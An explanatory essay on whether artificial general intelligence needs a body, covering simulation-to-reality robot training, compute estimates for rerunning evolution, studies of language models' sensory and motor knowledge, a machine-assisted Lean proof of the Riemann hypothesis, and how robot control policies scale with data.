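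Learning can make the errors worse. A system trained by trial and error keeps whatever earns a reward, including movements that work only because of a mistake in the simulator. If simulated feet grip the floor slightly too well, for example, the robot may learn a gait that depends on that grip.

OpenAI dealt with this by varying simulator settings in each practice run, such as the friction, the weight and size of the block, and the strength of the motors. The control program therefore had to learn movements that worked across many settings. On a real hand, it completed a median of 13 turns in a row before the hand dropped the block or got stuck, compared with a median of zero for a version trained without the variations.

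The variations increased the simulated experience the system needed from about three years to 100. The system still performed worse on the real hand than in simulation, where the median was 50, the most the test allowed. Rudin's team also trained its robot in simulation, and the robot then walked on real ground. So the gap between simulation and reality can be narrowed, but each success involved a single skill and mostly rigid objects.

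### Rerunning evolution

Babies may learn quickly because evolution has already done much of the work. In the worst case, a machine would have to repeat that work too. Cotra estimated its size by adding up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons:

- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- The typical animal over that time was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s.
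- About 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment, which makes 10^25 FLOP/s in total.

Over 10^16 seconds at 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution would use 10^41 FLOPs. At that rate, it would use as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's entire training in about a minute and a half.

Cotra gave this starting point a weight of 10% and thought there was a roughly 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She expected engineers to search more efficiently than nature did, because wild populations are larger than a search for intelligence would need and an animal's survival depends heavily on luck. Engineers could test directly for the abilities they want.

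Sempere objects that the sum counts the computation done by neurons but leaves out the environment they responded to. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulated worm would likewise need a simulated environment. If each worm's environment took only as much computation as its neurons, the total would double. If every worm had its own copy of Minecraft, the total would reach 5 × 10^48, though it would be lower if worms shared copies.

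In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, but made little headway. They instead looked for a physical upper limit by calculating how much computation the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. The result was 6 × 10^40 FLOPs at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of a human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. This limits how much computing animals could have done, but simulating their world on a computer could take far more.

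The 2026 reassessments of Cotra's report mainly concern her forecast, which placed transformative AI around the 2050s. Alexander now considers that too late and mainly blames her estimate of how fast training methods would improve. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data suggest that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Combined with hardware growth, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Her estimates all assume 2020 methods, so six years of threefold gains would reduce the estimate of 10^41 to about 10^38. But those gains come from systems such as language models and may not carry over to a process like evolution.

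Alexander also says that the evolution estimate hardly affects the forecast, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes this argument. Over 90% of the evolution estimate comes from nematodes, and the computation inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how people evolved. The reply treats this as a sign that the method no longer reflected reality.

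This is a good reason not to treat 10^41 as the amount of computation a machine would need. It is a weaker objection to using the figure as a ceiling, since counting irrelevant worms only raises the ceiling. Sempere's point is a stronger objection to that use, because a ceiling that leaves out the environment may be too low. The figure is best taken as a very rough estimate of the animals' share of the computation.

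### Experience at the speed of the world

More processors can shorten all of these calculations, but not experiments in the real world. Cotra notes that developers can choose how many times a second a model runs, and that training with long horizons would require thousands of runs a second to finish in a reasonable time. This works in a simulator, but running a real robot's model a thousand times faster doesn't speed up its arm.

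Developers are unlikely to wait 30 years. Epoch AI finds that training runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomical. To collect 30 years of experience in nine months, a company would need 40 robots working day and night. If the system needed 100 lifetimes of experience, as GPT-3 did, the company would need 4,000 robots. If it needed 10,000 lifetimes, as AlphaStar did, the company would need 400,000. The number of robots and people to repair them would then limit training more than the number of chips.

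Recordings avoid some of this waiting, since a computer can process a year of video in far less than a year, but they don't let the learner run its own experiments. Robots working in parallel can run experiments, but only ones that fit within the training period. Forty robots could each tend a young fruit tree for nine months without learning how pruning affects its tenth harvest. A simulator could skip ahead to that harvest, but only if someone had already worked out how the tree would grow.

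## What do models without bodies know about the physical world?

People have written down how smoke smells and how to carry a full cup, and a language model can be trained on these descriptions without anyone having to repeat the experiences. A model trained only on text has never sensed or moved anything, so researchers can use it to test the claim that concepts need a body. Studies of people can't test this in the same way, because even someone born without sight or hands has had other bodily experience.

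### People and models rate the same words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran this test on 4,442 English words, using human ratings from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how good, exciting or large something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

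The researchers gave almost the same instructions to four models of the 2023 generation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. When the researchers asked how strongly the model experienced each thing, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how strongly humans experience each thing instead. The study therefore tests what models know about human experience. Knowing about an experience is less than having it, but may be enough for many tasks.

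It compares ratings in two ways. One is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order in which two raters place the words. If d is the difference between a word's ranks in the two lists and n is the number of words, then, as long as there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In an invented example, people and a model rate three words for smell and taste from 0 to 5.

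| | Smell (people) | Taste (people) | Smell (model) | Taste (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Soup | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People and the model both rank rose highest for smell, soup highest for taste, and hammer lowest for each, so both correlations are 1. But the model rates the taste of roses much too high. The other method, representational similarity analysis, can detect this because it uses all the ratings together, treating each word's ratings as coordinates and measuring the distance between words. For people, the distance from rose to soup is √((5 − 4)² + (1 − 5)²) = √17, or about 4.1.

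| Pair | Distance (people) | Distance (model) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and soup | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Rose and hammer | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Soup and hammer | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Rose and soup are the closest pair in both columns, but the other two pairs swap ranks. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 − 6 × 2/24 = 0.5.

### Similarity falls for the senses and for movement

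GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Because people disagree with one another, Xu, Peng and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They tested four models on 18 features, for a total of 72 comparisons.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Model about as close to people as people are to each other |
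|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Motor | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The distance method gave similar results, though they varied by model. For the two GPT models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but 0.21 lower for motor features. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features.

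GPT-4 had all six successes on sensory and motor features. On vision, touch and hand actions, it agreed with individuals slightly more than they agreed with each other. This may be because a model trained on many people's writing answers like an average person, and an average answer is usually closer to one person's answer than another person's is. Still, GPT-4 reached the level of agreement found between people on some sensory and motor features without having a body.

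GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features linked to sight, including touch, since people can usually see what they touch. The strength of a feature's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Learning from images is the obvious explanation, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the causes. Any benefit from images came from receiving them passively.

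Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write little about how they move, in which case better recordings would help. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved, and a system might need to act to acquire it.

### How much of the gap is missing knowledge?

A model may score low on ratings because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not use that knowledge when asked for a number. Several studies suggest that the second explanation accounts for part of the gap.

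Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and used simple regression to predict them from representations learned from text alone. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. In *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026), a small neural network predicted the Lancaster ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word appears. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the mean, and it did better than guessing on all 11 senses and body parts.

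Its errors were smallest for taste and smell, although the Chinese study found the weakest correlations there. People rate most words near zero on both, so a program can guess near zero and rarely be far wrong, even if it ranks the words poorly. Because both studies trained their programs on some of the human ratings, they show that text contains a good deal of information about the senses, but not that a chatbot will use it.

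Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a specific task, can make a model use what it knows about the physical world. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words and tested it on others. The similarity of its ratings to people's, measured by the distance method, rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score on English words to 0.577, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings of movement.

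However, training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved the model's ratings. The model may have learned more about how people use a rating scale than about experience. The scores before training also suggest a problem with the scale, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight correlated slightly negatively with people's, even though much simpler programs can predict such ratings from text.

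Even changing the prompt has some effect on how closely a text-only model's internal states match those of a vision model. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models captions of pictures and asked them to imagine seeing the scene. They gave the pictures themselves to a vision model. They then used the internal states to find each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and counted how many were the same.

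Without the prompt to imagine seeing, a model that read the name of a fried rice dish wrote about where in Asia it is popular, and its internal state was close to the one for a species of lizard from Sri Lanka. With the prompt, it described rice, omelette and sauce, and its internal state was closest to those for other foods. The prompt also increased the overlap with the vision model, and a prompt to imagine hearing had a similar effect for sound. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the description had to suit the scene to increase it.

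### Concepts learned from predicting words

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal states instead of using rating scales. Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, was trained only to predict the next word in text. They gave it example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded its internal state just before it answered. With 24 examples, the model named the right thing 89% of the time.

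The researchers used these states to predict human judgments about thousands of objects:

- **Categories.** They sorted objects into groups such as animals and food with 91% accuracy.
- **Scales.** For 48 of 52 combinations, such as the speed of animals, the predicted ratings correlated above 0.5 with people's. The median was 0.82.
- **Odd one out.** People saw pictures of three objects and chose the one that didn't belong. The model's states predicted their choice 52% of the time, where chance is 33% and the limit set by human disagreement is about 68%.

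The states also predicted activity in the visual areas of people's brains as they looked at pictures of the objects. A system trained only on text can therefore arrange objects such as cheetahs and lorries much as people do.

It differed most from people on colour, followed by texture and shape. Blind people also have patchy knowledge of colour. Both gaps may arise because people rarely mention that a thing has its usual colour.

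### Free association

The largest remaining difference between people and models appears in a task that doesn't ask about the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe, or creativity. Following an earlier study of people, they sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then measured whether the words that drew many answers of a given kind from people also drew many of that kind from models.

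| Task | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 235 other abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 qualities | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and their lists were more like one another's than like people's. When the models instead rated words on qualities such as colour, emotion and self-motion, their answers were much closer to people's. Larger models' ratings were closer still, but size made no reliable difference to the lists.

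The people in the first listing study answered in German and the models in English, but the second study found the same gap with different words and categories. More seriously, the human figures measure agreement between group averages. Any one person's list would also fall well short of 0.97, so a model can score low without being less typical than an individual person. The models' shared bias towards verbal associations is harder to dismiss. Models that had not been trained further to act as assistants were somewhat closer to people, so part of the bias comes from that training.

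The results are consistent with a model that has learned about bodily experience but does not use that knowledge by default. A person asked about "fear" may remember a racing heart, whereas a model produces related words unless the question calls for something else.

### Does the difference affect performance?

Chlapanis and colleagues found that stronger models did not have a smaller gap in free association. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, though both are far more capable than many of the smaller models in the study. The gap should shrink as models improve if it holds them back in general, but these two became better at most tasks without having to associate ideas as people do.

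Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that, across 67 models, those whose concepts were arranged more like LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of language and reasoning. But they measured similarity to another model, not to people. The link may arise because larger models with better data both arrange concepts more alike and score higher.

Wang and colleagues had a text-only model answer 2,334 questions about pictures from written captions. Prompting the model to imagine seeing raised its score slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1, but did not help on questions that involved calculation or translation.

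In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published a test of physical reasoning made up of written questions about everyday tasks, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle (by squeezing the bottle, holding it against the yolk and letting go). People chose the better of two answers about 95% of the time, and the best model did so about 77% of the time. Within roughly a year, a larger text-only model reached about 90%.

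In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a model that learned by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips in which one was impossible, such as one where an object vanished while behind a screen, and measured which clip departed further from its predictions. On one set of clips, it identified the impossible one 98% of the time. V-JEPA had never touched an object or chosen what to look at, so this result counts against Mitchell's premise that passive systems don't learn what a body would teach them, at least for basic facts like whether hidden objects still exist.

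The success did not extend to harder scenes. On another Meta test that year, which used more complex and realistic clips, most models performed at chance while people were almost perfect. Models also had trouble with the layout of rooms. In late 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues tested people and models on distances, directions and routes in videos of indoor spaces. People scored 79% and the best model 45%. About a year later, a model trained on several hundred thousand such questions scored around 67%.

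Newer models have overtaken the ones that earned these scores, so the scores are a poor guide to what systems could do by late 2026. They are more useful for showing how models improved without a body, through more text, more video and practice on spatial questions. The scores measure how well models recognise and predict events, which is easier than moving a hand to cause them.

### Mathematics without a body

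The embodied theory's account of abstract thought sounds like its least plausible part at first, and its supporters have worked hard to defend it. By late 2026, there was much more evidence on whether a system without a body could do abstract work at the highest level.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

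The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

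In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe moving fluids. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof is an imperfect example of thought without a body, because a human expert guided the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent working with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A person who writes only one prompt has much less opportunity to supply whatever a model might lack without a body.

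### Does mathematics rest on bodily metaphor?

In 2000 the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematics from bodily experience. In their account, arithmetic begins with collecting objects and walking along a path, a set is a kind of container, and infinity is a repeated action that people imagine as finished. Mitchell cites evidence for a more general form of this idea, that abstract concepts rest on physical models.

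The results of 2026 refute the claim that doing mathematics requires physical experience such as collecting objects or walking. If it did, a system without that experience should fail, especially on new problems, where it can't repeat what others wrote. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the main estimate in the proof uses chains of "theta lifts" and Galois representations, which are far removed from counting objects.

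A defender could point out that "lift" is a bodily metaphor, and that Claude learned mathematics from people who speak of limits that functions approach and spaces that contain points. Models may well use these metaphors, since they are common in the text they learn from. If so, metaphor can help a system that knows "approach" only from how people use the word. The programs that checked the proof only apply formal rules to symbols, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on metaphor, though metaphor might help someone find a proof.

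It may still be true that human mathematics grew out of handling and counting things, and that mathematicians need pictures and motions to understand a proof. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain why the statement is true. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers, but its second draft ran to 265 pages and was far from finished. People may need bodily metaphors to follow the argument, even though a machine without a body helped find it.

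These results say less about physical knowledge, since nobody has to know how heavy anything is to write a proof.

### Borrowed experience

Skeptics reply that the models learned from people with bodies, which is a strong objection to nearly all of this evidence. Descriptions of how a rose smells came from people who had smelled one. Even the Riemann proof depends on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people spent years building. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention that some researchers have suggested language serves as a surrogate body for such models. On this view, a language model does not count as a mind without a body.

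The reply is right about where the knowledge came from, and it predicts the gaps fairly well. If models learn about human experience through text, they should be weakest where people write least, and they are weak on movement, colour and texture. Images should help with whatever people can see, and they appear to have done so. If having a body were part of having the concept, it would be harder to explain why pictures, a few thousand ratings or a different prompt make models much more human-like.

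But skeptics who reply this way give up the claim that the machine itself needs a body, since several billion people have already had the experience. An AGI without a body could learn from their records, just as a historian can understand a war that ended before they were born. To keep the stronger claim, skeptics have to name something an AGI would need that no record can pass on.

The remaining claim is about data. Learning from human records is inefficient, since models need far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. The records are also incomplete. No text can record what happens when someone handles a material that nobody has yet made, so somebody or something has to try it. People also leave out much of what they do know. A recipe writer may tell the cook to press an avocado gently near the stem without giving the force in newtons or describing how the flesh yields. Sensors on a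 glove could record both, no matter who wore it.

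## Does scaling work for robots, and must they be human-like?

A robot needs a body to fold shirts, whichever theory of cognition is right. The open questions are whether robots can learn physical skills through general methods and scale, as AI systems did with Go and language, and whether their bodies have to resemble a person's.

### How developers train a robot policy

A robot policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into a robot's movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a sequence with four stages:

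1. **Images and text.** The developers start with a model that has already learned from pictures and writing, so it can recognise a shoe and follow a written instruction.
2. **Recorded movements.** People do everyday tasks with handheld grippers while cameras record them. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of this in homes, shops, factories and offices, without using robots. Another AI model describes how the scene changes in each short clip, and the policy learns to predict the movements that produce the change.
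3. **Robot data.** The policy then trains on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot recordings, paired with the kind of instructions people normally give.
4. **Examples of a new task.** For a job such as refilling a printer, the developers add about ten hours of examples.

Some developers also let the robot practise. The robotics company Generalist does this with reinforcement learning, and its robots can end up working faster than in the demonstrations.

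Xiaomi's policy produces a short stretch of movement at a time by starting with random numbers and correcting them in five steps. During training, the researchers mix a recorded movement a with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the difference, a − ε. If the correct movement is 10 centimetres forward and the random starting value is 2, the difference is 8, and adding a fifth of it five times gives 3.6, 5.2, 6.8, 8.4 and 10. Starting from noise also helps when there is more than one good movement. For example, the policy can settle on a path to the left or right of a cup, whereas averaging the two paths would knock the cup over.

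Other policies first predict what the cameras will see as the task proceeds, then work out which movements would produce those views. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes one such policy. AgiBot could train the prediction part on video that contains no record of a robot's commands, and the movement part on failed attempts.

These systems learn tasks such as grasping a cup from data, without hand-written rules. The method is general in Sutton's sense, though people still choose the data and the sensors.

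### More recordings, more success

AgiBot ran the broadest test of whether more data helps. It trained four versions of its policy, on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings. A real robot then used each version to attempt 100 tasks ten times each, including stacking, pouring and stirring coffee with chopsticks. The rooms, lighting and objects were new, and the policy received no extra training for the test. The success rate rose with each increase in data, from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. The number of tasks completed at least once rose from 39 to 76.

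The robots also succeeded more often at skills that appeared in more of the data. Across 19 kinds of skill, those with ten times as many relevant hours had about seven times the odds of success. Multiplying the odds by seven turns a 20% success rate (1 to 4) into about 64% (7 to 4). The amount of data may not fully explain this, because the skills people record most may also be easier. Consistent with this pattern, the robots did worst at working a zip, which had only 16.4 hours of data, failing all 240 attempts.

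In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can learn from video of people using their hands. The video was first-person and mostly showed ordinary activities in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the position of each wrist and finger. The researchers trained a robot control model on this data, then on up to 100 demonstrations of each test task on a robot with human-like hands. The tasks included taking one card from a tight deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partial success, was 0.30 after 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 after 20,000.

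Human video is less useful when there isn't much of it. In *UniWAM* (2026), researchers trained a policy on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without a similar amount of human video. Adding the video made the results worse with the smaller datasets and began to help at about 1,000 hours.

Xiaomi's researchers tested their policy on four tidying jobs, such as putting away shoes, in rooms that were not in its training data. They could use only about 20,000 hours of the handheld recordings for this comparison because their compute was limited.

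| Study | Data varied | Where tested | Result with least data | Result with most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | Real robot, 100 tasks | 17% | 44% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Real robot, five tasks | Score of 0.30 | Score of 0.71 |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 robot hours | Simulation | 35% | 67% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | None to 20,000 hours | Real robot, four tasks | 26% | 75% |

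Generalist has the largest collection. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that the company had 270,000 hours of data on people and machines handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Generalist's models also improved steadily with more data, on tasks from building with Lego to packing fast food. Like the others, the company saw no sign that the improvement was about to stop, but it found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

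### What the curves leave open

The Bitter Lesson is about compute, but most of these studies vary the amount of data, and they don't cleanly separate the effects of the two. AgiBot's versions differed in training compute as well as data. Even the 300-hour version started with parts already trained on more than 30,000 hours of recordings, so its 17.1% is not what a robot would achieve with 300 hours of data in total.

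Two companies varied the size of the model. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 61% with about 2.6 billion weights to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion, though its researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Generalist found that models with one billion weights stopped benefiting from more training, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Larger models therefore help robots too, provided there is enough data, but cheaper chips do not speed up the people who collect that data with grippers.

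Another question is how far the curves can continue. The UniWAM researchers fitted their prediction error, a measure of how far the policy's movements are from the recorded ones, with the formula

L = 0.03205 − 0.00302 × ln D,

where D is the number of hours of data. Each doubling of the data takes the same amount off the error. But the formula reaches zero at about 41,000 hours, and an average squared error cannot fall below zero, so the line must bend before then. Generalist fitted a power law instead, in which each doubling removes the same fraction of the error. That can continue indefinitely, but each improvement is smaller than the last.

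Success rates are also low when the tasks are varied. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased their robot data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and saw steady gains. They then tested the policy on 100 tasks with each of four robots. Although it had trained on 130 demonstrations of each task, it succeeded only 17% of the time. Three rival policies had success rates between 4% and 13%. Xiaomi's policy set a record on RoboDojo, a varied set of simulated tasks, with a success rate of 13.9%.

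One recent result supports Sutton more directly. Most policies that predict future images reuse a vision component trained earlier for another purpose. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also trained this component on the robot data, and their policy beat versions that had the same pretraining but kept the component fixed. However, the network tended to discard information about motion because this made prediction easier, and the researchers had to design a remedy.

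### Precision may scale worse

Fitting a plug into a socket takes more precision than placing a towel, which can land a centimetre from its target and still look tidy. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needed to put a square peg in a square hole as they made the gap between them smaller.

The number of failures fell with more data, but much more slowly for a tight fit. By their fitted curves, halving the failures took 2.6 times as many demonstrations when the gap was 10 millimetres, and 38 times as many when it was 4 millimetres. They describe the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate as

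log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the gap, c is the finest gap the system could ever manage, and m and n are constants that depend on the task and the success rate. As P approaches c, the required data grows without limit. Suppose a gap 2 millimetres above the limit takes 10 times as many demonstrations as a very loose fit. Then a gap 1 millimetre above it takes 100 times as many, and half a millimetre takes 10,000 times.

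Better equipment and examples lowered the limit. It was 2.35 millimetres in the main experiment and 3.85 without a camera on the robot's wrist. It fell to 1.27 when the researchers used demonstrations that pushed the peg straight in, without hesitating at the entrance. The clarity of these demonstrations mattered more than the reliability of the program that produced them, which failed about half the time at a gap of 5 millimetres. The researchers kept only its successes.

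The study tested imitation in simulation, with one training run for each combination of gap and data. A robot that practised and learned from its own failures might do better. But if the formula holds on real machines, collecting more of the same data is a poor way to make a robot precise, and choosing the right sensor can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations it needs.

### The 100,000-year data gap

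Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large model of text and images learns from. By comparison, the largest set of remote-controlled robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

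He doubted that simulators or online video would close the gap. Simulators work well for robots that fly or walk but are unreliable for handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture is very hard.

Goldberg's answer is to put robots to work now by combining learning with classical engineering, which uses explicit models of geometry and physics. His company, Ambi Robotics, took this approach with its parcel-sorting machines. Over four years they handled more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which can help train the next machines. Goldberg accepts that Sutton will be right eventually, but asks when. The Bitter Lesson also describes hand-coded systems taking an early lead, but in Goldberg's plan the early system gathers the data its successor needs. The Robot Report describes a heated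 debate among roboticists over whether to follow this plan or concentrate on collecting more data.

The gap narrowed quickly after he wrote. By April 2026, Generalist had more than 500,000 hours of data, or 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. But the collection had nearly doubled in five months, and if it kept growing at that pace, it would get there in about five years. Recording that much data would take about 440,000 people working full-time for a year, and at $20 an hour, their wages would come to $18 billion.

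Nobody knows whether 100,000 years is the right target. The figure is based on how much data language models need, but a robot policy that starts from a language model doesn't have to learn what a cup is from robot data. Zheng and colleagues also showed that human video is more useful than Goldberg expected, even with noisy estimates of finger positions, though they used footage from head-mounted cameras rather than ordinary YouTube videos.

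But 100,000 years of data might not be enough. In AgiBot's test, the odds of success roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued from 30,000 hours to 100,000 years, the robot would still fail about 6% of the time. A trend measured over two tenfold increases is weak evidence about the next four, but it suggests that robots will need something besides more of the same kind of data to be reliable in unfamiliar places.

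### Can a robot become dexterous without touch?

Goldberg's objection is about the amount of data, while Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the data is the wrong kind. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to teach humanoid robots by showing them video of people's hands. Video doesn't record how hard a hand presses or when an object starts to slip. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, according to a Fortune (2025) article on the essay.

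Machine learning transformed speech recognition, but Brooks points out that engineers first processed the raw sound with methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out what a listener needs to hear. He thinks learning succeeded because people had chosen inputs that kept the important information. By that reasoning, a system that learns manual skill from pictures alone lacks much of the important information from the start.

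He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of the demonstrations robots learned from in 2025. Robots had no force readings at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no useful touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Folding towels doesn't require better sensing, finger control or precision, which may be why so many robots do it. Holson suggests harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

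Zheng and colleagues' experiment gives a partial answer. The inputs they describe are camera images and readings from the robot's joints, even for tasks that seem to need touch, such as separating a card from a deck or working a syringe. The wrist cameras faced the palms, so they showed some of what a person would feel. Joint readings can also carry a little information about force, because a finger that stops short of its target has probably met something. A version trained without data on finger positions often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Recording the fingers in detail reduced these problems without adding touch.

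People's sense of touch may also help indirectly. Someone using a handheld gripper feels the object resist and adjusts, so their movements reflect forces that the recording may leave out. Generalist gives a similar reason for preferring wearable devices to remote control, where the operator feels little and moves slowly.

None of this shows that a robot can match a human hand without touch. Each of the five tasks in the experiment had its own demonstrations, and Brooks complains that robot hands do one task in a video and can't do the next task. His argument conflicts with the Bitter Lesson less than his tone suggests, because a touch sensor is not built-in knowledge. If he is right, robots need better touch sensors, but general methods can still do the learning.

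### What does a human-like shape add?

Makers of humanoid robots give two main reasons for the shape. A robot built like a person can use stairs, handles and tools made for people, so nobody has to rearrange the workplace. It can also learn more easily from video of people, because its cameras and joints are in similar places to human eyes and joints.

The evidence supports the second reason for hands. Zheng and colleagues converted the recorded finger positions into movements of a robot hand with 22 movable joints, which worked better than recording only the wrist. They expect skills to transfer better from people to robots as robot hands become more human-like.

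But several results show that skills can move between bodies that differ a good deal:

- **From people to three fingers.** Zheng and colleagues also tried their method on a smaller robot with three-fingered hands. After further training with a small amount of data from that robot, it succeeded over 30 percentage points more often than without the human video.
- **From a gripper to robot arms.** Xiaomi's 100,000 hours came from handheld devices that look nothing like a human hand, and what the policy learned carried over to robots.
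- **From one robot to another.** A second AgiBot model supplied less than 2% of the data in the final stage of training. As the total grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, its success rate still rose from 13.4% to 31.1%.
- **Across a thousand bodies.** Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy to control about 1,000 simulated bodies, divided almost equally between humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged ones. It then controlled real robots without further training.

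The body still matters in small ways. AgiBot's second robot was worse overall but better at shaking and stirring, apparently because its wider gripper held large containers more firmly. In Wu and colleagues' test, the one two-legged humanoid succeeded 16% of the time, and the three wheeled robots 12%, 19% and 21%. The researchers had fixed every robot's base and waist in place, so the test didn't measure whether legs help, but the humanoid frame had no obvious advantage for work at a table.

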